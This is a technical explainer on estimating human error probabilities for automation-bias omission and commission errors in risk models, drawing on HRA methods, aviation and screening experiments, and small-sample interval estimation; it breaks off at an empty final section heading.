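# Estimating Human Error Probabilities for Automation-Bias Omission and Commission Errors

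## Human error probabilities and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system that gives advice or raises alerts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two forms it mostly takes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong directions from the system. The system, or aid, can be anything from a warning light to an AI model, as long as a person still makes the decision.

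Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of risk assessment that identifies the errors people may make in a technical system and estimates their probabilities. Engineers developed it from the 1950s onward, first for nuclear weapons work and then for power plants. Psychologists began studying automation bias much later, through experiments with students and pilots. To estimate the probability of an automation-bias error, an analyst has to incorporate results from those experiments into the engineers' models.

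### Risk models and human failure events

In a quantified risk assessment, an analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Kelly and Boring (2009) call these three questions the risk triplet in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator. The usual tool is the event tree, a diagram that begins with an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail.

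The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains event trees in its glossary with a parachute jump. The jump is the initiating event. The main chute either opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve either opens or fails. Two of the three paths end with the jumper landing safely and the third ends with a casualty. The probability of a casualty is the probability that the main chute fails multiplied by the probability that the reserve fails *given that the main chute has already failed*. With invented probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, that makes one death in 100,000 jumps. The condition is easy to overlook, but if the same tired person packed both chutes, the reserve is more likely to fail on jumps where the main chute has failed.

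Human actions enter the tree in the same way as chutes. If the reserve opens only when the jumper pulls a handle, "the jumper does not pull the handle in time" becomes an event with its own probability. It can be a branch of the tree, or one of the causes that the analyst lists underneath a branch, next to a broken rip cord. This is a human failure event, which the NRC defines as the failure or unavailability of a component, system or function because of human inaction or inappropriate action. The event is defined by its effect on the system, so panic and a stiff glove lead to the same event, although they may require very different probabilities.

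Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure event*, complain that HRA practitioners have never agreed whether a human failure event is a single failed task or the failure of a larger objective. They favour the second definition, under which an operator who forms a wrong mental picture of the plant has made a human error, and the wrong diagnosis that follows is the human failure event. They also point to comparisons of thirteen HRA methods in which analysts arrived at markedly different probabilities even though the organisers had fixed the events in advance.

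A human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error, under stated conditions. If reviewers miss 12 of 300 planted defects, the HEP is 0.04 for those reviewers, that type of defect and the time they had. Accident records tend to lack the number of opportunities. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by the US road-safety regulator of at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot played an apparent role. That count is not enough to calculate an HEP because it leaves out the times when Autopilot failed and the driver took over in time.

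Kelly and Boring give rough HEP ranges of 0.001 to 0.01 for ordinary performance, 0.00001 to 0.0001 for exceptionally good performance, and 0.1 to 1 for poor performance, where 1 means an error every time. They warn of a temptation in regulated industries to push the values lower than people can achieve. Analysts express the spread around an HEP as an error factor. A median of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 gives a range from 0.0002 to 0.005, with a 5% chance that the value lies beyond each end.

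### Nominal values and performance shaping factors

Analysts seldom have a count of errors for the exact situation in front of them. Many HRA methods therefore supply a nominal value, an HEP for a broad type of task in unremarkable conditions. The analyst multiplies it by performance shaping factors, numbers that stand for whatever makes an error more or less likely in the case at hand. In SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC's analysts use, the nominal value is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. A highly complex diagnosis carries a factor of 5:

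0.01 × 5 = 0.05

The error probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05. Extra time would multiply it by 0.1, lowering it to 0.005.

Most of the judgment goes into deciding what to multiply. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) write in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that the action value rests on error rates for tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial, while "diagnosis" covers all thinking, even the decision to act. Deciding whether an aid's advice is right is therefore diagnosis. They tell analysts to move a factor away from 1 only when they have enough information and the condition drives performance. They also warn against counting one influence twice, for instance by scoring a shortage of time under both available time and stress.

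SPAR-H's eight factors are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes. Reliance on an aid is not one of them, though an analyst could stretch ergonomics or work processes to cover it. The method's base values also derive from THERP, a handbook from the early 1980s. THERP drew on reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert judgment, which are unlikely sources of evidence about how people read an AI model's summary. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, can account for reliance on an aid more easily. The analyst breaks an action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and works out the HEP from the ways each can fail. Omission errors would fit most naturally under detection. Commission errors could fall under understanding or decision-making, depending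 on whether the person misread the situation or deferred to the aid.

### Automation bias and complacency

A spelling checker shows the difference between the two errors. Someone is answering a letter from a Dr Mosier. The checker underlines "Mosier" and proposes "Hosier", and the writer accepts the change although the signed letter is lying on the desk. That is a commission error: the advice was wrong, the evidence against it was within reach, and the writer followed the advice. Two lines further down the writer has typed "form" for "from". Both are English words, so no underline appears, and the mistake goes out in the post. That is an omission error. (Had the checker underlined "recieve" and the writer waved the warning away, it would have been the opposite failure, an override error.)

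"Omission" and "commission" had different meanings in HRA before they were applied to automation bias. In the older usage, which Kelly and Boring teach, omission is failing to do something required and commission is doing something one shouldn't, whether or not there is an aid. If an operator leaves a pump off because the aid wrongly advised that no action was needed, the error is a commission in the automation-bias sense, since the operator followed bad advice, but an omission in the older HRA sense. An analyst who takes a rate from one literature and applies it to the same term in the other can easily end up with the wrong number.

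CBS News reported on an experiment in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling checker switched on. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, students with high verbal test scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while weaker students averaged 12.3 and 17. Converting these counts to HEPs would require knowing how many errors were wrong words left uncorrected, how many were correct words changed, and how many opportunities the letter offered for each.

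The term "automation bias" comes from NASA-supported work in the 1990s by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. Airlines and regulators had been automating cockpits to remove human error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, raises the possibility that aids create new kinds of errors more than they remove errors. Because people might miss the same things without an aid, the first experiment in the report compared people working with and without one.

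Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. They knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others.

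| Event | Errors with the aid | Errors without the aid | As an HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid silent (6 events) | 2.44 | 0.18 | 0.41 with, 0.03 without |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 3.92 | no comparison possible | 0.65 |

Both aided figures fall in Kelly and Boring's band for poor performance. They come from students doing an unfamiliar task, so they aren't suitable for direct use in a model of a control room. If anything, the scoring was lenient, because pressing any button counted as noticing the event. The students also differed widely. One followed none of the six wrong directives, and 23% of the aided group followed all of them.

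The aided students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so blind trust does not explain the result. They also gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for the students who worked alone. An organisation that looked only at average accuracy would have good reason to buy the aid, but it would miss the harm in the few cases where the aid fails.

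Complacency, meaning reduced checking of an aid that has so far been reliable, was studied separately from automation bias, in research on how people monitor machines. Raja Parasuraman and his collaborators did much of this research. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and identified monitoring failures and biased decisions as two of its results. Researchers still treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects for years afterward.

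Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, someone operating a joystick alongside a mostly reliable aid checks the raw gauges less often. If the aid then misses an event, the person misses it too. If the aid gives wrong advice, the person overlooks the reading that contradicts it or gives it too little thought. The strength of the effect depends on the person, the situation and the aid together, which makes a single HEP hard to justify.

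The account fits Skitka's experiment well, though not perfectly. If the students had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but Skitka found no significant difference. One null result isn't enough to refute the account, but it leaves unclear where the spare attention went.

In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experienced people as well as in novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and the bias affected teams as well as individuals. Training may still lower the rate, but an analyst cannot set the HEP near zero just because the people doing the checking are professionals.

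### The human check as a safety barrier

Organisations that use AI for serious work often say that a person reviews its output, and a risk assessment may then credit that person as a safety barrier. In an event tree, the reviewer is the backup if the AI fails. The barrier's value depends on how often the reviewer fails when the AI has already failed.

In Skitka's figures, the aid was silent on 6 events in 100. Unaided people missed 3% of such events, and an analyst using that rate would calculate 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018, or about 2 missed events in 1,000. People who had the aid missed 41%, which gives 0.06 × 0.41 = 0.0246, or about 25 in 1,000, more than thirteen times the first estimate. The lower estimate treats the person's failure as independent of the aid's, but the aid's silence is part of the reason the person missed the event.

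Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, discusses this problem among reviewers of nuclear safety cases, who may soon receive summaries, conformance checks and anomaly flags from AI tools. He thinks a harder question than the usual one about model accuracy is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" He worries mainly that, over months of correct output, reviewers will learn that checking is usually a waste of time and come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong. An aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most harm only after reviewers have learned this, so a human error rate measured in the first weeks of use could be far too low two years later. Adding reviewers may not help, since each can assume that another has done the checking.

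Stein acknowledges that slow review has protections a cockpit lacks, such as time, several layers of scrutiny and the duty to justify conclusions in writing. He also concedes that direct evidence is scarce, because few regulators yet use such tools on any scale. The paper warns of a risk but does not give an HEP. It suggests estimating one by inserting deliberate errors into the tool's output, without telling the reviewers, and recording how many they find. The share they miss is the HEP to use in the event tree.

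An analyst without such a test has to estimate the probability from published experiments. The first step is to define the failure event precisely enough that two people would count the same errors and the same opportunities for error. The analyst then extracts those counts from studies, along with the error rate of comparable people who had no aid, and adjusts the resulting rate for differences between the workplace and the laboratory in how much of the task the aid does, how often it fails, and how skilled its users are. Finally, the analyst compares the adjusted rate with the tabled values of THERP and of HEART, another standard HRA method, and explains any large difference. The analyst also has to estimate override errors using the same steps, because a reviewer who learns to distrust the aid may also start rejecting correct advice.

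## Defining the failure events to be counted

Two analysts reviewing the same cases will count the same errors only if they agree on what was true in each case, what the aid displayed and what the person then did. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at a patient's X-rays and decides whether to recall her for further tests, while an aid marks areas that may be cancer. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) separates the aid's errors from the radiologist's. The aid fails if it leaves a cancer unmarked or marks healthy tissue. The radiologist fails by sending home a patient with cancer or recalling a healthy one, and can make either error whether or not the aid has failed.

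### The truth-by-advice table

| What is true | Aid raises a flag | Aid is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Real event | Person responds: correct. Person dismisses the flag: override error | Person finds the event anyway: correct. Person misses it: omission error |
| Real event, but the aid names the wrong cause | Person finds the right cause: correct. Person treats the wrong cause: commission error | Does not arise |
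| No event | Person dismisses the flag: correct. Person acts on it: commission error | Person does nothing: correct. Person acts anyway: an ordinary false alarm |

If a radiologist recalls a healthy patient whose X-ray has no mark, the mistake is not one of the three events because the aid had no part in it. Alberdi and colleagues also borrow the terms "compliance" (acting because of an alert) and "reliance" (not acting because there is no alert) from research on warnings. Undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

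Analysts can easily overlook the middle row. Suppose that an aid in a chemical plant correctly reports falling pressure in a tank but blames a leaking valve, when a pump has failed. The operator closes the valve and the pressure keeps falling. With only two rows, the analyst would count a detection by the aid and a response by the operator. But closing the valve is a commission error, because the operator followed wrong advice that the pump's own readings contradicted. If the operator instead finds the diagnosis absurd and ignores the whole alert, that is an override error, because the alert was right. The analyst should therefore record the alert and the diagnosis as separate outputs.

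Some nuclear regulators already take misdiagnosis seriously, whether or not an automated aid is involved. According to *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018), the British regulator expects plant operators to search systematically for possible misdiagnoses and to model the failures that follow.

### The events as products

A demand is one occasion that calls for a decision, such as one patient's X-rays. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the two error rates are:

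Commission errors per demand = P(aid gives wrong advice) × P(person follows it | wrong advice)

Omission errors per demand = P(event) × P(aid silent | event) × P(person misses it | event, aid silent)

The omission formula needs an extra factor because an aid can be wrongly silent only when there is something to report. Wrong advice can come with or without an event, so its probability has two parts:

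P(aid gives wrong advice) = P(no event) × P(false alert | no event) + P(event) × P(wrong cause named | event)

If a false alert leads to a needless test and a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment, the analyst should keep the two events separate throughout the analysis, with a separate rate for how often users follow the automation in each.

Analysts also need to distinguish the error rate per event from the rate per demand. Skitka's figures gave 0.0246 omission errors *per event*. In a workplace where only one case in fifty contains an event, the rate *per demand* is 0.02 × 0.0246, or about 1 in 2,000, so confusing the two rates would produce a fiftyfold error.

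Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derive a related formula for patients who do have cancer:

P(radiologist fails) = P(radiologist fails | aid succeeds) × P(aid succeeds) + P(radiologist fails | aid fails) × P(aid fails)

The first term covers override errors, in which the aid marked a cancer but the radiologist still sent the patient home. The second term, multiplied by the share of patients with cancer, is the omission rate. A study that reports only the total number of missed cancers combines the two kinds of error.

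Strigini and colleagues show that multiplying the aid's miss rate by the radiologist's unaided miss rate can give the wrong probability that both miss a cancer, even if the radiologist never sees the aid's output. The correct probability is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive when the cancers that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Suppose half of all cancers are easy and neither misses them, while each independently misses 40% of the other half. Each then misses 20% of all cancers, and the product is 4%. But both miss 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of all cancers, twice the product.

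Seeing the marks may also change how the radiologist searches and judges. Strigini and colleagues could not rule this out and dropped the simpler model. The last factor in each product therefore has to be estimated from cases in which the aid failed. Even that estimate may not apply exactly to screening. They point out that trials of such aids use a much higher proportion of cancers than the less than 1% found in screening, which may itself change how people read.

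### Omission and commission in the older HRA vocabulary

He and colleagues trace several versions of the older HRA meanings. In THERP, commission covers any incorrect performance of a task, such as choosing the wrong switch, taking steps out of order or acting too late. *Multidisciplinary Framework for Human Reliability Analysis* (Barriere, Wreathall and colleagues, 1995) defines a commission error more narrowly, as an overt, unsafe action that changes the plant's configuration and leaves the plant in a worse state.

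The same slip can result in an omission error or a commission error, depending on its effect on the plant. For example, an operator might skip a step in a procedure. If the step would have started a piece of equipment, the result is an omission error. If the step was a caution that the next one applies only under certain conditions, the operator may perform the next step when it is unsafe, resulting in a commission error.

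Neither version refers to an aid, so all four combinations with the automation-bias terms can occur:

| What happened | Automation-bias term | Older HRA term |
|---|---|---|
| Aid wrongly advises stopping a pump, and the operator stops it | Commission | Commission |
| Aid wrongly advises that no action is needed, and the operator leaves the pump off | Commission | Omission |
| Aid raises no alert, and the operator does not start the pump | Omission | Omission |
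| Aid raises no alert about a full tank, and the operator opens a valve to fill it further | Omission | Commission |

The analyst can avoid the confusion by recording two facts about each event instead of a single label. The first is whether the aid gave wrong advice or was silent, which determines which error probability applies. The second is the effect on the system, either a missing required action or a harmful action taken, which determines where the event goes in the risk model.

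An existing risk model may have no place for a commission error. He and colleagues report that most nuclear risk models treat a human response as either carried out correctly or not carried out at all, with no branch for a harmful action after an accident has begun. Of the 17 organisations that answered their question about such actions, four explicitly modelled them and their consequences. An analyst who adds an automated aid to one of the other models can insert the omission "operator leaves the pump off" fairly easily, but the commission "operator stops the pump on the aid's advice" may need a new branch.

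### What the definition must state

Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, ask for a definition that describes the failed human action and links it to the affected systems in the risk model. The definition of an automation-bias event also has to state that contradicting information was available, that there was time to check it, and that nobody corrected the error before it did harm. For breast screening, the definition of an omission event might read: "Despite having the normal reading time, the radiologist does not recall a patient for further tests when her cancer is visible on the X-ray but unmarked by the aid, and no second reader reverses the decision."

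Requiring that the person had information that could reveal the aid's error keeps failures of the aid from being counted as human errors. The students in Skitka's study had gauges that were always right, so they could have caught every wrong instruction. If the aid had been their only instrument, following it would have been reasonable. Such cases still belong in the risk model, but as failures of the aid with no human backup.

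For time, IDHEAS-ECA has a separate calculation. One probability, Pc, covers failures of thinking and acting, and another, Pt, covers the chance that the action needs more time than there is. They combine as follows:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

With invented values of 0.05 for Pc and 0.02 for Pt, the HEP is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069. If someone accepts wrong advice because the deadline left no time to look at anything else, the case belongs under Pt. Also including it in the rate of following wrong advice would count it twice.

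Corrections can also be counted twice. Many experiments score the first response, which gives an error rate before any correction. The analyst can use that rate and add a recovery branch to the event tree, or use a rate that already excludes corrected errors and add no branch. He et al. expect recovery to be less likely when operators have misunderstood the situation than when they intended the right action but slipped. Someone who has accepted a wrong diagnosis has misunderstood the situation, so a recovery rate taken from slips would be too high.

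### Hard cases

Some cancers are so faint that the radiologist would have missed them without any aid. By definition, a miss is an omission error only if the aid's failure to flag the cancer caused it, but nobody can tell this from a single case. It is best to count every miss, since the harm to the patient is the same, and to estimate the aid's contribution across the whole group by comparing its error rate with that of similar people who worked without the aid.

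It can also be hard to decide whether someone had "no means of checking". A radiologist always has the X-ray, but on some X-rays the cancer is barely distinguishable from healthy tissue. A practical rule is to treat the information as available if competent people without the aid find the event at least some of the time. Whatever threshold the analyst chooses, they have to set it before looking at the errors, or they will end up shifting it towards whichever answer is more convenient.

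A person may also check, see the contradicting evidence and agree with the aid anyway. These cases count, because the event is defined by what the person did with the evidence available, whether or not they looked at it first. Alberdi and colleagues describe a similar case in screening. A radiologist decides to recall a patient, sees that the aid has marked nothing, and changes the decision to no recall, which the procedure for using the aid forbade. If the patient has cancer, this is an omission error by someone who had already noticed the cancer. The analyst should note whether the person looked, because IDHEAS-ECA treats failures of detection, understanding and decision-making separately, and a reminder to look at the X-ray would not have helped this radiologist.

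### Silence and low-risk scores

Many AI tools score every case, so unlike a warning lamp, they always produce an output. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, group low-risk scores with missing alerts and propose a separate mechanism for both, "AI Omission Trust", which is the tendency to take either one as evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of what the clinician knows about the tool's miss rate. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they confine to recommendations that the tool actively makes.

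That is narrower than the usual meaning. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that already includes omission errors. AI Omission Trust is better understood as one possible cause of omission errors than as a new kind of event. An analyst who added it to the model alongside omission errors would count the same missed patients twice.

Karraz and Shahin also argue that the two mechanisms need different remedies. One known remedy for over-reliance makes clinicians commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's output. They believe this cannot help when the AI is silent, because without a recommendation there is no moment at which to intervene. The argument doesn't quite work, because a radiologist who must write down a judgment before seeing the output cannot know whether a flag is coming. The rule therefore covers the silent cases too, unless only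 a flag triggers it. The proposal is still conceptual and has no error rates to support it.

When a clinician misses a disease after a low-risk score, the incident report may describe an ordinary oversight without mentioning the AI, so omission rates taken from incident reports are likely to be too low. Stein writes that the absence of an alert may reflect only the limits of what a tool can detect, or gaps in its training data.

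The analyst needs a rule for distinguishing advice from silence. One workable rule is to classify an explicit recommendation against acting ("no treatment needed") as advice, and a blank screen or a score below the alert threshold as silence. Recording which of the two kinds of silence occurred lets the analyst separate them without recounting if later data show that people miss more after a low score than after a blank screen.

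### One pooled event or two

Omission and commission errors need separate probabilities, although a single "automation bias" event would be simpler. Suppose a study finds that people act on 20% of false alerts and miss 50% of the events on which the aid is silent. If the study has equal numbers of each, the pooled rate is 35%. Now suppose that in use, the aid raises 50 false alerts in 1,000 cases and is silent on one real event. The separate rates predict 10 commission errors and half an omission error. The pooled rate predicts about 18 errors and does not show how many are needless tests and how many are missed diseases.

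There is also no fixed ratio of omission to commission errors that an analyst could use to split a pooled figure. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions (commission errors) more often than they missed unannounced events (omission errors). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reported the reverse, with 13.5% more omission than commission errors when the software was wrong. However, the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions, simple tasks with interruptions.

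The remedies also differ. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low. That may stop people from following doubtful advice, but it doesn't help when the aid fails to issue an alert, because there is nothing to label. Making the aid more sensitive reduces the number of silent failures but usually produces more false alerts. Alberdi and colleagues warn that false alerts take time to process and may lead people to disregard correct ones, which adds override errors.

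The best argument for pooling omission and commission errors is that both may come from the same lapse, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention. If that lapse were the only cause, one probability of not checking would be enough for both.

The evidence suggests that complacency does not explain all automation-bias errors. Wickens and colleagues let people work with a faultless aid in a process-control simulation, then withdrew its advice from one group and gave another group wrong advice. Both groups became less accurate, but the wrong advice did much more damage. The comparison is imperfect, because losing advice on a fault is not the same as failing to notice the fault. In breast screening, Alberdi and colleagues found errors that complacency could not explain and that could occur even among people who said they distrusted the aid. One possible explanation they give is that radiologists,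 who cannot recall everyone, start to demand stronger evidence before recalling a patient whose mammogram the aid has not marked, and they may do this while paying full attention.

The argument from attention gives the analyst a reason to treat the two events as dependent. Barriere and colleagues list shared performance shaping factors among the causes of dependent human errors, and a heavy workload that stops people checking could raise both error rates on the same shift. The risk model should keep two events with separate probabilities, but let those probabilities rise together when the shared conditions worsen.

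## Turning a study's results into an error probability

Experiments on AI advice often test whether people do better with it than without it, so the main result is seldom the figure an analyst needs for a risk model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that the most common measure, reported in 16, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. Overall accuracy combines cases in which the aid was right with cases in which it was wrong, and an analyst needs separate results for the cases in which it was wrong.

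### Extracting the counts

Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft collection of error data for the NRC, want both halves of an HEP, the errors and the opportunities, to come from the same context. For an automation-bias error, the context is that the aid has already failed. The analyst can extract the rate in four steps:

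1. Find the trials on which the aid failed, keeping wrong advice separate from silence.
2. Count the errors on those trials only, and divide by the number of those trials.
3. Find how often comparable people erred on the same cases without the aid. This is the unaided baseline.
4. Compute an interval around each rate.

An analyst may first need to check how the researchers scored the aid. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged 40 news headlines with the help of ChatGPT. The scoring counted the model as incorrect whenever it was unsure. It was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and called only 4 of them false. An error rate from all the "incorrect" trials would therefore mostly describe what people do when the aid gives no verdict, which makes it a poor estimate of commission errors.

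The baseline has to come from the same cases because the cases the aid gets wrong are often hard for people too. It can come from a control group, an earlier session with the same people, or answers people gave before they saw the advice. In a colonoscopy experiment that Berger and colleagues also used, 21 doctors classified 504 growths from video, first without advice and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The AI drew a green box around the growth in both sessions, so the first session gives a baseline for diagnosing a growth but not for spotting one.

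Xing and colleagues also record whether people worked under a time limit, because an error rate measured when people had too little time already includes Pt, the probability of running out of time.

### Five measures from one data set

In this invented example, 20 inspectors each judge whether 50 welds are cracked or sound. For each weld, they write down an answer, see an automated aid's answer and then give a final one. The aid is wrong about 10 of the welds.

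| | Aid wrong | Aid right |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 200 | 800 |
| Inspector wrong at first | 60 | 200 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 42 | 0 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 6 | 100 |
| Inspector wrong at the end | 96 | 100 |

When the aid was wrong, the inspectors erred in 60 of 200 first answers, so the unaided baseline *u* is 0.30. They erred in 96 final answers, so the total error *a* is 0.48. Papers may report any of these five measures:

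| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total error with wrong advice, *a* | 96 / 200 | 0.48 |
| Excess error, *a* − *u* | 0.48 − 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Share of would-be-correct answers lost, (*a* − *u*) / (1 − *u*) | 0.18 / 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Switch rate after an initial answer | 42 / 140 | 0.30 |
| Share of all consultations that turned right into wrong | 42 / 1,000 | 0.042 |

The highest value is more than eleven times the lowest, although the inspectors and welds are the same throughout.

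The total error, 0.48, is the conditional probability to use in the event tree. The excess error is the part the aid added, and it matters when an organisation is deciding whether to use the aid.

The formula for lost answers comes from economics. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) discusses it in relation to research on whether Fox News persuaded viewers to vote Republican. Some viewers would have voted Republican anyway, so the formula divides the increase in Republican votes by the share of people who would not have voted Republican otherwise. Here, the people open to persuasion are the inspectors who would have been right on their own.

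The formula is exact only if wrong advice never corrects anybody. Then everyone who errs alone also errs with the advice, and *a* − *u* is the share of people whom the advice misled. In the example, six corrections cancelled out six of the 42 losses, so the formula gives 0.26 when the true value is 42 / 140 = 0.30. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Jun and Lee, 2025) shows that without this assumption, the formula gives only a lower bound (or zero, if the result is negative). The upper bound is *a* / (1 − *u*), or 1 if that is smaller. If the analyst knew only *a* and *u*, the true value for the welds could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.69.

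This measure is useful when the workplace has a different baseline from the study. If a plant's own inspectors err on 10% of such welds, and wrong advice turns the same 0.26 of their correct answers into errors, their total error probability would be 0.10 + 0.26 × 0.90 = 0.33. But more skilled inspectors may be harder to mislead, so the analyst would need to justify keeping the 0.26.

The switch rate leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the aid before seeing its advice. An analyst who used it as the HEP would miss 54 of the 96 errors. Calculating the switch rate also requires an initial answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected. Asking for an initial answer is a way to reduce over-reliance, so these experiments may underestimate errors in a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start.

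The last measure, 0.042, depends on how often the aid fails. If the aid had been wrong about 5 welds instead of 10, the figure would have halved, even if the inspectors had treated its advice the same way. The measure already includes the aid's failure rate. Multiplying by that rate again, as the event tree would, gives 0.2 × 0.042 = 0.0084. The correct probability of a wrong final answer after wrong advice is 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.096.

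### Checking what "over-reliance" means

Measures with the same name can have different formulas. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view in which any wrong final answer after wrong advice is over-reliance, which gives 0.48 for the welds. Their own formula divides the number of changes from right to wrong by all initial disagreements with the aid, including the 200 in which the aid was right. That gives 42 / 340 = 0.12. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the fraction of interactions with incorrect AI advice in which the user switches to that advice. With all the wrong advice in the denominator, that would be 42 / 200 = 0.21.

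Two other common measures are easier to interpret. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the aid contradicts them. Here it is 98 / 140 = 0.70, so the switch rate for wrong advice is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The "switch fraction" in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) pools switches to right and wrong advice. For the welds it would be 142 / 340 = 0.42, which doesn't show that 42 of the 142 switches were harmful.

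*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also describes "weight of advice", the degree to which people shift their answer towards the aid's on a continuous scale. The analyst can treat this as an error rate only if they know how large a shift would cause harm. Whatever a measure is called, it helps to write down its numerator and denominator before copying a figure.

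### Inferring acceptance without an initial answer

If people see the advice from the start, researchers can't count how often they switch to it. In four of the ten data sets in *Beyond AI advice*, one group worked alone and another had the aid, so Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance by comparing the two groups on each case.

Suppose the aid is wrong about a case, and 80% of the unaided group disagree with it. This 80% is the potential for change. If only 60% of the advised group disagree, the actual change is 20 percentage points, and the acceptance rate is 20 / 80 = 0.25. Berger and colleagues average these rates across cases, separately for correct and wrong advice. When there are two possible answers and the advice is wrong, the acceptance rate is (*a* − *u*) / (1 − *u*) calculated for each case, so it relies on the same assumption that the advice moves nobody away from the answer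 it recommends.

They set the rate to zero when the whole unaided group already agreed with the aid, or when the advised group moved away from the aid's answer (a negative change or a ratio above 1). The first rule can pull the average down, because it counts a case with no room for change as zero even though that case gives no information about acceptance. The second can push the average up, because it removes chance differences in one direction and keeps those in the other.

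For example, take three cases with rates of 0.25, undefined and −0.20. Under the zero rules, the average is 0.08. Dropping the undefined case and keeping the negative one gives 0.025. With so few cases neither average means much, but an analyst who has the raw data should calculate both.

Across all ten data sets, Berger and colleagues estimated that people accepted 34% of correct advice that contradicted them and about 20% of wrong advice that did so. The 20% is a switch rate, so it excludes cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases and wrongly contradicted the person in 13%, which leaves 10% where both made the same mistake. The total error probability when the advice is wrong is therefore roughly (10 + 0.20 × 13) / 23, or 55%. This estimate is crude because it combines averages across very different tasks, but it is much closer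 than the switch rate to the probability required for an event tree.

### Intervals for small samples

If three of ten people follow a wrong recommendation, the observed rate is 0.3, but a true rate of 0.1 or 0.6 could also produce that result. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for samples this small and has zero width if nobody errs. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that it can also be unreliable in large samples. With a true rate of 0.005, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time for 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time for 592.

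For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys interval is convenient for risk analysts because it comes with a probability distribution that they can put straight into a model. For *x* errors in *n* trials, the distribution is

Beta(*x* + 0.5, *n* − *x* + 0.5)

Its mean is (*x* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1), and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which any spreadsheet can calculate, are the limits of the 95% interval. The analyst sets the lower limit to 0 if nobody erred and the upper limit to 1 if everyone did.

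| Errors in 10 trials | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.78 to 1 |

A result of no errors among ten people is thus compatible with an HEP of 0.2. Brown and colleagues note that the Jeffreys interval performs poorly when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1, and examine a modified version that corrects this. When none of *n* people makes the error, a more cautious upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 0.31 for ten people. If the HEP were 0.31, all ten would avoid the error only 2.5% of the time.

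Excess error also needs an interval, because both rates it depends on are uncertain. If *a* and *u* come from separate groups, the analyst can draw a value from each rate's distribution, subtract, and repeat this several thousand times.

### Repeated trials by the same people

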